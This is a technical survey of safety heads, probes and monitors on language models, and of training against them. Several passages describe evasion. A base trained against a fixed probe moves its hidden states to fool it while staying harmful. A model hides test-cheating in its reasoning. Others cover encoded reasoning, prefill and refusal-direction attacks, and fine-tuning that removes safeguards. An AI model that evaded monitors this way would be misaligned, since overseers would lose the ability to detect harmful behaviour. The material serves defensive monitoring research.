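A reward head gives an answer a score r = w·h for how much people would like it, and developers use such scores to train other models. The training data consists of pairs in which a person preferred answer 1 to answer 2. The usual loss is

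L = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

Its gradients at the two hidden states are equal and opposite:

∂L/∂h₁ = −(1 − σ(r₁ − r₂)) · w, ∂L/∂h₂ = (1 − σ(r₁ − r₂)) · w

If the preferred answer leads by 0.5, the factor in front of w in the gradient is 0.38. Training moves the two states apart along w, which starts as a random direction if the head is new. The reward loss doesn't penalise the base for losing information that the head ignores. With w = (2, −1), for example, the states (1, 0) and (2, 2) both score 2, so training could merge them without increasing the loss. Scoring a new kind of answer might later require that distinction.

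*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) addresses this problem by regularizing the hidden states. One way to do this is to keep the output matrix and train on a language-modelling loss alongside the reward loss. In the earlier two-token vocabulary, the state (1, 0) gives token A a probability of 0.73, while (2, 2) gives it 0.5. Merging the two states would make the model worse at predicting text, so the language-modelling loss penalizes it.

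The language-modelling loss serves a different purpose here from the restraint on a safety head, which protects the text the model writes. Developers usually make the reward model from a separate copy of the base and never use it to write, so the loss is worth adding only if it helps the reward model judge unfamiliar answers, which is the benefit the paper claims.

### A warning token in the vocabulary

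Each row of the output matrix is already a small readout of the last hidden state. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) turns one of these rows into a harm detector. It uses LoRA adapters to train the model to give a reserved, otherwise unused token a higher probability while writing harmful text. The provider can monitor this probability at every step and filter the token out before the user sees the answer.

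To build a training example, they take a harmful answer, choose a random position i, and insert the red flag token there. The loss has three terms:

L = α₁ · KL_benign + α₂ · KL_after + α₃ · CE_flag

CE_flag = −Σⱼ ln q(flag | prompt, answer before token j), with j running from k to i

The last term raises the flag's probability at every position from a minimum offset k up to the insertion point. KL_after trains the model to continue the rest of the harmful answer after the flag as the original model would have continued without it. KL_benign keeps the model's probabilities on harmless conversations close to the original's.

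None of the terms trains the model to refuse or makes a harmful continuation more likely than it was under the original model, so a developer can combine the method with ordinary safety training. But the loss has no KL term for harmful text before the flag, where the cross-entropy keeps raising the flag's probability. Xhonneux and colleagues choose early insertion points more often than late ones, so the KL term covers more of each answer.

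In principle, the flag can work with almost no effect on the text. Suppose the flag takes a share ρ of the probability and every other token's probability falls in proportion. The divergence KL(original ‖ new) is then −ln(1 − ρ). The paper's detection thresholds are 0.001 for two of its models and 0.01 for the third, so a flag at the lower threshold adds a divergence of about 0.001. If the provider removes the flag and rescales the other probabilities, it recovers the original ones exactly. Real training also changes the other tokens' probabilities relative to one another, and the KL terms have to limit this drift.

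The KL terms put the trained model first, which helps suppress false alarms because this order heavily penalizes giving any probability to a token the original model almost never uses. If the original gives the flag a probability of one in a billion and the trained model gives it 0.001, the divergence is about 0.013, or 13 times its value in the reverse order.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5 on 159 harmful prompts. In one attack, the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer, and in another, the attacker sampled up to 16 answers and kept any that complied. The method stopped nearly all attacks of both kinds on all three models, and scores on MMLU and another standard benchmark barely changed. The evaluation counted both refusals and flags as successes, so these rates reflect the models' existing safety training as well as the new detector.

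The detector was weaker against attackers with access to the model's internals. Removing the direction in the hidden states that controls refusal stopped the flag on Mistral and Phi-3.5, but not on Llama. A provider that keeps its weights private is less exposed to this attack.

The researchers also tested the flag after another kind of update, in which an attacker fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples. Adding their adapter to the altered model recovered much of the detection. A version trained to give the flag only at the start of an answer did much worse. A detector that developers can add back after an update would be useful because fine-tuning often breaks linear heads, but the test covers just one model and one attack.

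The results are hard to compare with those for safety heads for two reasons. The experiments had 159 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.6%, well above the 0.1% that Anthropic used for its heads. The baselines were the original models, an adversarially trained model and the fixed-position flag, but not a linear head on the frozen base, so we can't tell whether detecting harm required changing the base.

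### Training the reasoning to be easier to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of misconduct, but the reasoning sometimes has little to do with what the model does next. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the connection between the model's reasoning and its actions without using a head, a monitor or any safety labels during training.

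For a prompt x, they sample n pairs of reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ. They reward each pair by how much better its own reasoning predicts the output than the group's reasoning does on average:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ln q(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) · Σₖ q(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. With two pairs and a one-token output, suppose the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If both pieces of reasoning give it 0.8, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning tells a monitor nothing about which output will follow. The method caps the highest quarter of rewards in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

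A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless-looking phrases signal particular outputs. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model's output probabilities, given the same reasoning, can move from the original model's. They measure the distance with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared ratio of new to old probabilities and subtracts 1. They apply the reward only to the reasoning tokens and the limit only to the output tokens.

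The model's overall behaviour can still change under this limit. Suppose reasoning A leads to correct code 90% of the time and reasoning B 10% of the time. A model that uses A for a tenth of its attempts and B for the rest is right 18% of the time. If training raises A's share to half, the model is right 50% of the time, even though what it writes after each kind of reasoning hasn't changed.

Anwar and colleagues measured the effect on safety monitoring with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They cut off its reasoning at different points and tested whether monitors could predict if the continuation would be safe. Two of the three monitors were language models that read the text, and the third was a linear head on the last token's hidden state. The table shows the unsafe rate and balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, so guessing gives 50%.

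| Benchmark | Unsafe continuations | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3.5-35B | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The linear head improved by 3 to 9 points even though no head had sent a gradient into the base. Part of the gain could come from changed behaviour, since the model wrote different reasoning and fewer unsafe continuations on two of the benchmarks. But on SORRY-Bench, the head gained 5 points while the unsafe rate hardly changed. The head appears to have been refitted for each version of the model, so we can't tell from the gain whether a head fitted before this training would still work.

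Another experiment started with a model that earlier training had taught to cheat on programming problems, by passing the visible tests while failing hidden ones, and to conceal this in its reasoning. The method reduced cheating from 86.3% to 26.6% of attempts and raised fully correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and the monitor wrongly flagged 3.9% of other attempts. Without the χ² limit, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of other attempts, and only 20.7% of programs were correct.

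They then gave the new model's reasoning to the old model and had it write the code. The old model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, against 48.2% when the new model wrote the code itself. So training had mostly changed the reasoning, and the old model could already write correct code from it.

The method also made some reasoning longer. On a set of ethical judgements, the average length of a 20-billion-parameter model's reasoning rose from 33 sentences to 61, so each answer took more compute to generate.

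### Which results apply to safety heads

The case for restraining the base applies most readily to safety heads. Kapoor and colleagues' KL penalty improved the confidence estimates, and the argument for a language-modelling loss in reward models applies whatever the head scores. A developer therefore has a reason to restrain the base even if nobody will read its text. The benefit varies by task and can be negative, as in Obeso and colleagues' work, where restraint slightly reduced detection.

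Estimating confidence in written answers and detecting invented entities required training the base along with the head. In both tasks, the model must compare a claim with what it has learned. Detecting harmful requests may depend less on training the base, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind built effective heads for it on frozen bases.

Joint training can also make some labels outdated. Whether the model knows an answer can change as the base trains, so labels that record this, like those Kadavath and colleagues used, may describe only the original model. Labels for statements the model believes to be false have the same problem.

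Training a reward head doesn't set an alarm threshold for its scores. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, r₁ − r₂, so adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 has no fixed meaning. A developer who trained a safety head on pairs of more and less harmful answers would have to set the threshold separately, using harmless traffic.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* suits a developer who is willing to change how the model reasons and behaves. It offers no way to improve a head while keeping the model's text fixed. The red flag token comes closer, but its KL terms only discourage drift, and the same adapter is active when the model writes, so the text can still change.

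## Give the head its own trainable weights

A developer can freeze the base and give the head its own trainable layers, either by copying part of the base or by building a small network beside it. The added computation depends mostly on how early in the base these layers start.

### Retrained final layers

The simplest design copies the last layer or the last few and retrains the copy. The frozen base processes the text once up to the copied layers, and its hidden states then feed both the original layers, which generate text, and the retrained copy, which assesses safety.

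Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested a branch with its own trainable weights at Anthropic, on prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The branch avoids the problems they saw in training the main model to classify as well, which risked side effects on its other tasks, made the classifier harder to patch and complicated an already complex training process.

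The researchers used the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models as the base and the smaller ones as separate classifiers for comparison. Running one of these classifiers adds 25%, 9%, 2% or 0.6% to the base's computation, depending on the classifier. The researchers trained all the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. For the retrained layers, they appended a question about whether the dialogue contained information that enables biological harm, and trained the copy to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not".

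They also fitted three linear heads to the frozen base. The first reads the average hidden state of the prompt. The second scores every token, keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest score, and outputs the highest average. If the average starts at zero, one token that scores 0.9 raises it to 0.45, and three in a row raise it to 0.79, so a short harmful passage counts for more than a stray token. The third reads the last token of an appended question.

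The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Some used disguises absent from the training data, and about 2,500 were prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers. The measure was the detection rate averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so strict thresholds count as much as loose ones.

| Detector | Added computation | Closest separate classifiers |
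|---|---|---|
| Linear head, average state | 0.1% (illustrative) | worse than the 0.6% model |
| Linear head, running average | 0.1% (illustrative) | between the 2% and 9% models |
| Linear head, appended question | 3% | between the 2% and 9% models |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | about equal to the 25% model |

One retrained layer therefore matched a separate classifier that uses about six times as much compute. Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, so three of the compute figures are only illustrative. The 4.25% is consistent with 3% for the appended question plus 1.25% for one layer out of 80, but the researchers don't break it down.

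Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one, as the differences were within the noise between runs. All of these versions performed slightly worse than a fully retrained copy of the largest model. One layer may not always be enough, though. Cunningham and colleagues chose the end of the model because linear heads had worked well right up to the final layer. A property that is easier to read in the middle of the base model might need an earlier branch.

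On data resembling the training set, the retrained layers had a similar loss to much smaller classifiers, but they detected far more of the unfamiliar attacks. The researchers attribute the difference in detection to the larger base model, whose hidden states generalise better. A developer who compared the detectors only on held-out training data would have picked the wrong one.

A small detector can also screen prompts for a larger one. If the second stage is a full copy of the largest model, the total compute, as a percentage of that copy's, is the first stage's compute plus the share of harmless prompts it passes on. To stay under 5%, a retrained layer at 4.25% can pass on only 0.75% of harmless prompts, while the running-average linear head can pass on 4.9%. This explains why the linear head was the better first stage on the tightest compute budgets, even though the retrained layer detects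 more by itself. Using either as the first stage cut the full classifier's compute more than tenfold with little loss of detection.

None of the detectors were tested against attackers trying to beat them. The human testers had attacked other Claude models, without access to these classifiers. A detector that shares most of its layers with the model under attack could be easier to fool, and an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Anthropic's later production system was tested against such attackers, but its first stage used a linear head instead of a retrained layer.

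### An adapter for the detection pass

A private adapter needs far fewer new weights than a copied layer. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at Samsung for phones, where memory is scarce. To check a prompt or an answer, the system switches the adapter on and runs the text through the model again, with a classification head in place of the output matrix.

The adapter and head for an 8-billion-parameter Llama have about 10 million weights, while the separate Llama Guard 3 model has 8 billion. On BeaverTails, a set of labelled questions and answers, the adapter reached an F1 of 0.88 and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.68, but only the adapter had trained on BeaverTails. An older Llama Guard with all its weights fine-tuned on BeaverTails scored 0.85, with a false alarm rate of 10% against the adapter's 15%. The adapter therefore performed about as well as full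 fine-tuning.

The adapter transferred poorly to prompts that OpenAI had collected to test its own moderation system. It wrongly flagged 51% of the harmless ones, compared with 17% for Llama Guard 3. Elesedy and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's training data, BeaverTails, whose annotators had a low threshold for calling something unsafe. Freezing the base prevents that data from changing the chat model, but the detector still inherits the data's flaws.

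### The cost on an 80-layer model

A small adapter can still require a lot of computation. A transformer saves time by caching keys and values, the vectors attention uses to look up earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. An adapter in the first layer changes that layer's output, so the second layer computes different keys and values, as does every layer after it. The detection pass therefore can't reuse what the base cached while writing, and needs a full second run and a second cache.

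If the detector's private weights begin at layer 73, the first 72 layers stay unchanged. The detector can reuse the hidden states and cached vectors from those layers, so it only has to run eight layers of its own, or 10% of the 80.

The table shows this calculation for a model with the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with each number stored in two bytes. The adapters are rank 16 and are applied to every weight matrix in their layers.

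| Private weights | Added layer computation | Added cache for 10,000 tokens | Added weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | almost none | none | 8,193 |
| Copy of the last layer | 1.25% | 0.04 GB | 0.86 billion |
| Copy of the last 8 layers | 10% | 0.33 GB | 6.8 billion |
| Adapter in the last 8 layers | 10% | 0.33 GB | 0.02 billion |
| Adapter in all 80 layers | just over 100% | 3.3 GB | 0.21 billion |

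The full-depth adapter has about a quarter as many weights as one copied layer but takes 80 times as much compute to run. An adapter confined to the last eight layers needs few weights of its own and little compute, because it can share the original weights of those layers and start from the base's hidden states.

These figures cover only the text itself, and an appended question adds tokens that the frozen layers must also process. If the overseer checks a finished answer, the second pass can process all the answer's tokens at once and then discard its cache, so it takes much less time than writing the answer did. If the overseer scores each token as the base writes it, both passes run at every step and both caches stay in memory.

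Measurements on a smaller model agree with the arithmetic. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) duplicated the last two layers of a 32-layer model. This added 6.25% more layers, and they measured increases of 6.28% in computation and about 7% in running time.

### Side networks

A side network is a small separate transformer that reads the frozen base's hidden states at many depths. It can start near the bottom of the base and still cost little, because its own vectors are much shorter. Each of its layers mixes what the base computed with what the side network has worked out so far. In one recent version the input to side layer k is

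input = μₖ · W · h_base + (1 − μₖ) · h_side

where W shrinks the base's hidden state to the side network's width and μₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the layer takes from the base. Information flows only from the base to the side network.

Krishna and colleagues made their side network 16 times narrower than the base and first trained it to imitate the base's predictions. They compared it with a linear head, a separate model of the same size as the side network, and a full copy of the base fine-tuned through LoRA, which has to process the text again. The table gives AUROCs for detecting summaries that contradict their source documents.

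| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small separate model | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Linear head | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Side network | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned copy of the base | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Comparison with the small separate model shows that most of the side network's ability comes from the base's hidden states. The side network performed nearly as well as the full copy, with less than 1% more computation (about 5% more running time in unoptimised code). It also performed much better than the linear head on Mistral and Gemma.

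The gain was much smaller for hate speech, unsafe prompts and unsafe answers. Linear heads scored between 0.85 and 0.98 on these tasks, and side networks scored between 0.92 and 0.99. This fits the results for shared adapters and confidence heads, where extra training helped most when the detector had to check a claim against something.

Krishna and colleagues also used private weights to generate text. They trained the two duplicated layers to give safer answers and switched to them only for prompts that a side network classified as unsafe. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the average harm score fell from 0.58 to 0.11. The model's grade for ordinary conversation stayed at 7.07 out of 10, while standard LoRA training for safety lowered it to 6.37. Accuracy on MMLU still fell from 51.2% to 50.2%. Since the original model answers all unflagged questions, the loss must come from MMLU questions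 that the side network wrongly flagged.

A side network reads one particular base model, so it has the same problem as a linear head when that base changes. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) deal with this by generating a new side network for each fine-tuned version of a model. They fine-tuned a chat model on many ordinary datasets and trained a side network for each result. They then trained another network, called a hypernetwork, to predict the side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's average hidden state at each layer. To get a side network for a newly fine-tuned model, they only need to run that model on a few calibration prompts, without safety labels or further training.

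The side networks add 3–4% to the parameters of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter bases. On fine-tuned models that the hypernetwork had never seen, the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers fell from 19–31% to below 1%. Average accuracy on the models' own tasks stayed within 1% of its previous level, so the detector wasn't simply refusing nearly everything. But those tasks, such as maths and commonsense questions, rarely resemble harmful requests, which makes them an easy test for false alarms.

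### Reusing a layer that guesses ahead

Some recent models have an extra layer for speculative decoding, which speeds up generating text by guessing several tokens ahead, as Medusa's heads do. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) uses this layer, unchanged, as a detector.

The extra layer normally makes a guess by combining the base's last hidden state with the vector for the latest token. The detector puts a trained vector in that token's place, and a linear head reads the result. The layer has already cached its keys and values for the whole text, so each check takes one step of a single layer. A detector can repeat the step with a second trained vector. The system then discards the extra cache entries, so the guesses and the text don't change. With one vector on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the detector has only 8,192 trained numbers, half in the vector and half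 in the head.

The table gives accuracy on that model with two trained vectors. The neural network takes the last token's hidden state as input. MultiMax is the design Kramár and colleagues developed for long prompts. All the detectors in the last row were trained on the multilingual prompts in the row above.

| Task | Neural network | MultiMax | Speculative probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts the system prompt | 80.2% | 92.9% | 89.8% |
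| Reasoning goes in circles | 89.5% | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Reasoning explores several hypotheses | 76.5% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe multilingual prompt | 74.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| Unsafe prompt, WildGuardMix | 69.0% | 69.0% | 79.0% |

The first four tests have only 200 to 500 examples each, so gaps of two or three points may be chance. The 10-point lead on WildGuardMix is less likely to be chance, and performance on a new dataset matters more for a deployed monitor, but this is only one transfer test on one base model. Speculative probing also beat two 8-billion-parameter guard models on the multilingual prompts, but it had 10,000 training examples from that dataset and the guard models had none.

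How much compute one trained vector saves over MultiMax depends on the length of the text. For a 2,000-token text, the paper's formulas, which leave out constant factors, give about 25 million operations with one trained vector and 819 million with MultiMax. At 50 tokens, the length of a typical prompt in the multilingual set, the two methods take about the same number of operations.

The method needs a good extra layer. On MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose layer was added after the base was trained, accuracy on the several-hypotheses task was about 66%, below even the plain neural network's 68%. Zhang and colleagues tested only one base with this kind of layer, so the base itself may have caused the low accuracy.

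### Train the base first, then freeze it

A developer can also train the base first, then freeze it and train the heads. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SafeAtlas-VL* for a guard model that judges images, requests and answers. They first train every weight of a Qwen3-VL model for one pass over 1.5 million examples, teaching it to write out a safety level from 1 to 5 and a category of harm. They then freeze the model and train several small heads on its hidden states.

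The main head estimates the probability that the risk exceeds each of the first four levels. If these probabilities are 0.95, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, subtracting neighbouring values shows that level 3 is the most likely, with a probability of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Averaging the four and multiplying by 100 gives a risk score of 56. The score can separate two examples at the same level, which a written verdict can't do.

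The 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 79.7% on seven image-and-text tests, compared with 75.6% for the best earlier guard model tested. Three other heads, trained on the same frozen hidden states to imitate the verdicts of three existing guard models, agreed with them 81% to 90% of the time. The main ablations vary the labels and the scoring method but keep the training schedule fixed, so they don't show whether freezing the base before training the heads worked better than training everything together.

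Wang and colleagues' base only judges text that other models write, so it doesn't matter if the first stage changes its writing style. On a base that also answers users, the first stage could change the text as much as any other fine-tuning. The schedule would still have an advantage over joint training, because the developer only has to test the text once, after the first stage, and each head trains on hidden states that no longer change.

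### What private weights may be reading

Giving the head its own weights ensures that training it doesn't change the base's text, but the score may then be a new judgement of that text rather than a reflection of the state the base used to generate it. A head made from a copy of the last eight layers still starts from hidden states that the base computed while generating the text. A head with an adapter in every layer starts from the words and computes its own hidden states throughout, much as a separate guard model would.

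This hardly matters for detecting harmful requests, because the overseer wants to know about the text, but it matters a great deal for detecting dishonesty. Private weights that have learned to recognise false statements could flag an honest mistake as readily as a lie, and the detection loss wouldn't show the difference unless the training data included both.

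## Use the head's score to train the base

Score-guided training can lower the head's score by making the base write less harmful text, or by changing its hidden states while the text stays the same. A failure in joint training usually shows up as poor detection or worse text. In score-guided training, a failure can look like success, because the score falls even though the text is just as harmful.

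### Why a falling score is ambiguous

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, +2 for harmful text and −2 for benign text. The head's raw score equals the state, so its boundary is at 0. The hinge loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is max(0, 1 + score), which gives 3 for harmful text and 0 for benign text.

The base can bring the loss to zero by writing benign text, or by continuing to write harmful text while training moves every state down by 4. Harmful text is then at −2 and benign text at −6. The old head flags nothing, but a new head with its boundary at −4 still separates the two perfectly.

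Refitting the head removes the benefit of the shift. The refitted head's score is the state plus 4, so harmful text scores 2 again and the loss goes back to 3. Another shift would lower the loss only until the next refit.

A formula shows where the pressure on the base comes from. Write s(x, θ) for the head's score when a base with weights θ reads text x, and q(x) for the probability that the base writes that text. The slope of the average score over the base's own text is

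∇E[s] = E[s(x, θ) · ∇ln q(x)] + E[∇s(x, θ)]

The ln q(x) term changes which texts the base writes, and the ∇s term changes the hidden states for a text it has already written. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* samples an answer and then backpropagates through the answer's score, so the gradient of its head loss contains only the ∇s term. This gradient acts directly on the hidden states, where evasion is possible, and changes behaviour only because later layers use those states to choose the next token.

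### Fixed heads and refitted heads

The researchers wanted any safety to come from the head, so they started with models that had little of their own. For harmfulness they used a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal behaviour, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had a moderation mechanism. For honesty they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

They fitted the harmfulness heads on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails. At each step, the base answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, a head at layer 19 scored every token of the answers, and a LoRA adapter received one update. A KL penalty on 16 ordinary exchanges kept the base close to the original. Harmfulness training lasted 50 steps, while honesty training lasted 30 and used heads on layers 20 to 35.

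Some runs used a single linear head, and others used a group of 16 heads on nonlinear features, which flags a token if any of the 16 does. The heads either stayed fixed or were trained further after every update to the base, using the updated base's hidden states for the same 1,500 labelled answers.

When the head was fixed, its loss went to zero, but the StrongREJECT harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for every model and kind of head. For StrongREJECT, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives to a harmful request. The table shows scores on a separate set of 40 harmful prompts and the AUROC of a new linear head fitted after training.

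| Training | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | Fresh head, Mistral | Fresh head, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fixed linear head | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Refitted linear head | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Fixed group of 16 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Refitted group of 16 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The fixed heads failed as the one-number example predicts. The average states for harmful and benign text both moved down, and the harmful average crossed the boundary while the two groups stayed apart. Discarding the head and fitting a new one after each update worked about as well as refitting the old one, as did replacing the hinge loss with cross-entropy.

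The gap between fixed and refitted heads is far larger than the noise, but smaller differences in the table may not be. The Llama model trained with a refitted linear head scores 0.22 here and 0.35 in another comparison in the paper that uses the same 40 prompts.

Fresh heads reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness after training with refitted heads, close to what they reached on the untouched models. This is good for monitoring, but fresh heads did just as well on the models that had evaded a fixed head and remained harmful. A high AUROC for a fresh head therefore shows that the states still separate harmful from benign text, but it doesn't show that the base behaves better. The fresh heads were also tested on held-out BeaverTails answers, none of which the trained models had written.

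The researchers compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a base on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. On Mistral, refitted heads gave a better trade-off between safety and capability than DPO when training data was scarce. The two methods were about equal with 5,000 pairs.

### What the base wrote instead

The selected models trained with refitted heads explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, such as a script full of invented functions. Many were broken text, particularly from Mistral. One request for a strategy for posting fake reviews produced an empty numbered list that ran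 past 60.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a shorter 2026 paper on the harmfulness experiments, emphasises the benign reinterpretations. Given the broken text, "natural" overstates the result. The loss penalises states that the head scores as harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer contains, so an empty list satisfies it as well as a polite refusal does. Moving the states for a harmful request into the benign region may also make the later layers continue as if the request were benign, which would explain the recipe.

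Training did less damage to responses to harmless prompts. The trained models refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The researchers selected models that kept at least 95% of their average score across three capability tests, but some individual scores fell further. With a refitted linear head, Llama's instruction-following score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 and Mistral's from 0.45 to 0.39.

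The improvement was also easy to undo by accident. The Llama model trained with the refitted group of 16 went from a harmfulness score of 0.09 to 0.83 after fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The standard Llama 3 8B Instruct went only from 0.11 to 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrides the small adapter, and that the base underneath still complies with harmful requests. A developer would have to repeat the safety tests after any later update, even one that used only harmless data.

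### Honesty under pressure

The honesty results were clearer. The MASK benchmark records what a model says when asked plainly, then pressures it to say something else. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't contradict its earlier statement. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a refitted linear head, 0.70 with the nonlinear group of 16 and 0.75 with a linear group.

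In one test, the model played a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and had to answer yes or no when asked whether members had targeted people who left. The original model answered "No", though it had said the opposite when asked plainly. The trained model answered "yes". The researchers found none of the broken text that had appeared in the harmfulness runs.

Some of the gain may come from how the researchers chose which checkpoint to report. They evaluated each step on 100 MASK prompts and reported the most honest model that kept 95% of its capability, which favours runs where a checkpoint scored well by chance. With 100 prompts, each score also has a standard error of 0.04 or 0.05. The rise from 0.47 to 0.75 is too large to be explained by this error, but the ranking of the three head designs is less certain.

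Fresh heads distinguished honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the trained models and 0.99 on the original model. These answers came from the dataset that supplied the training labels, in which a model is instructed to deceive. On MASK, a fresh head reached only 0.73 on the original model and about 0.70 on the trained ones. Training against the head improved behaviour on MASK even though the head was a mediocre detector there, so an overseer couldn't have used it to confirm the improvement.

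### Scores as preference labels

The head can also choose between answers before training starts. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared this with penalizing the score directly. The base model was Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, and its task was to reply to toxic online comments.

For each comment, the original base wrote five replies. A linear head scored them, and the lowest and highest scorers became the preferred reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻. DPO then minimised

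L = −ln σ(0.1 · [ln(q(y⁺) / q₀(y⁺)) − ln(q(y⁻) / q₀(y⁻))])

where q₀ is the original base and q the trained one. The loss starts at 0.69, when the two models agree, and falls as the preferred reply becomes relatively more likely. It contains no hidden state and no head score. Wehner and Fritz had used the original base to write and score the replies, so moving the trained base's states couldn't change a label.

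They also ran the same procedure with a separate text classifier choosing the replies. The original base gave toxic replies 23% of the time. The other columns give the AUROC, measured after training, of the heads that chose the replies, heads that had no part in training, and fresh heads.

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | Heads used | Held-out heads | Fresh heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
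| Text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One head | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten heads | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with the heads' choices reduced toxicity without teaching the base to evade the heads. Surprisingly, training on the text alone (first row) damaged detection most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning the head's preferences encourages the base to keep the features the head uses. The fixed labels explain why the base didn't evade the heads, but not this difference, since the classifier's labels were fixed too. The difference may not replicate, because each method had only one training run.

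For the direct penalty, they fine-tuned the base on toxic comments and added the head's probability of toxicity to the language-modelling loss. Ordinary fine-tuning raised toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the penalty they rose to 35%, three fewer on 100 prompts. The AUROC of the head used in training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, while fresh heads stayed at 0.957 or above. It isn't surprising that behaviour changed so little, because the penalty applied to comments other people had written and the base could lower it only by changing its states.

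Wehner and Fritz also found that heads had quite different directions when trained on different samples of the same data. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, refitted heads turned by up to 90° during training. Some of that rotation could have occurred because many directions separate the data about equally well, rather than because the harmfulness signal moved.

### Scoring the text through a frozen copy

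Preference labels become outdated as the base learns to write answers unlike those in the labeled pairs. To score the new answers, a developer can pass each one to a frozen copy of the original base. The head scores each answer from the copy's hidden states, so changes to the base's own states don't affect the score. The score is then used as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more probable.

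Let θ₀ be the frozen weights, so the score is s(x, θ₀). It doesn't depend on θ, so the ∇s term disappears, leaving only the term that changes the text. A given text gets the same score throughout training. This method requires an extra forward pass for every answer. It also requires memory for the frozen copy, unless the trained weights are an adapter that the developer can switch off.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used this arrangement in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce invented facts in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One head locates factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each is invented. When a claim looks invented, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two reward heads that read the frozen original model then score the retractions and corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied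 the labels for all four heads. The reward also includes the original model's ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came from the model writing the rest of its answer more carefully after the system inserted corrections partway through, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also sampled 32 candidate corrections and used the reward heads to choose among them. Even without the training, the model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitor and inserted corrections.

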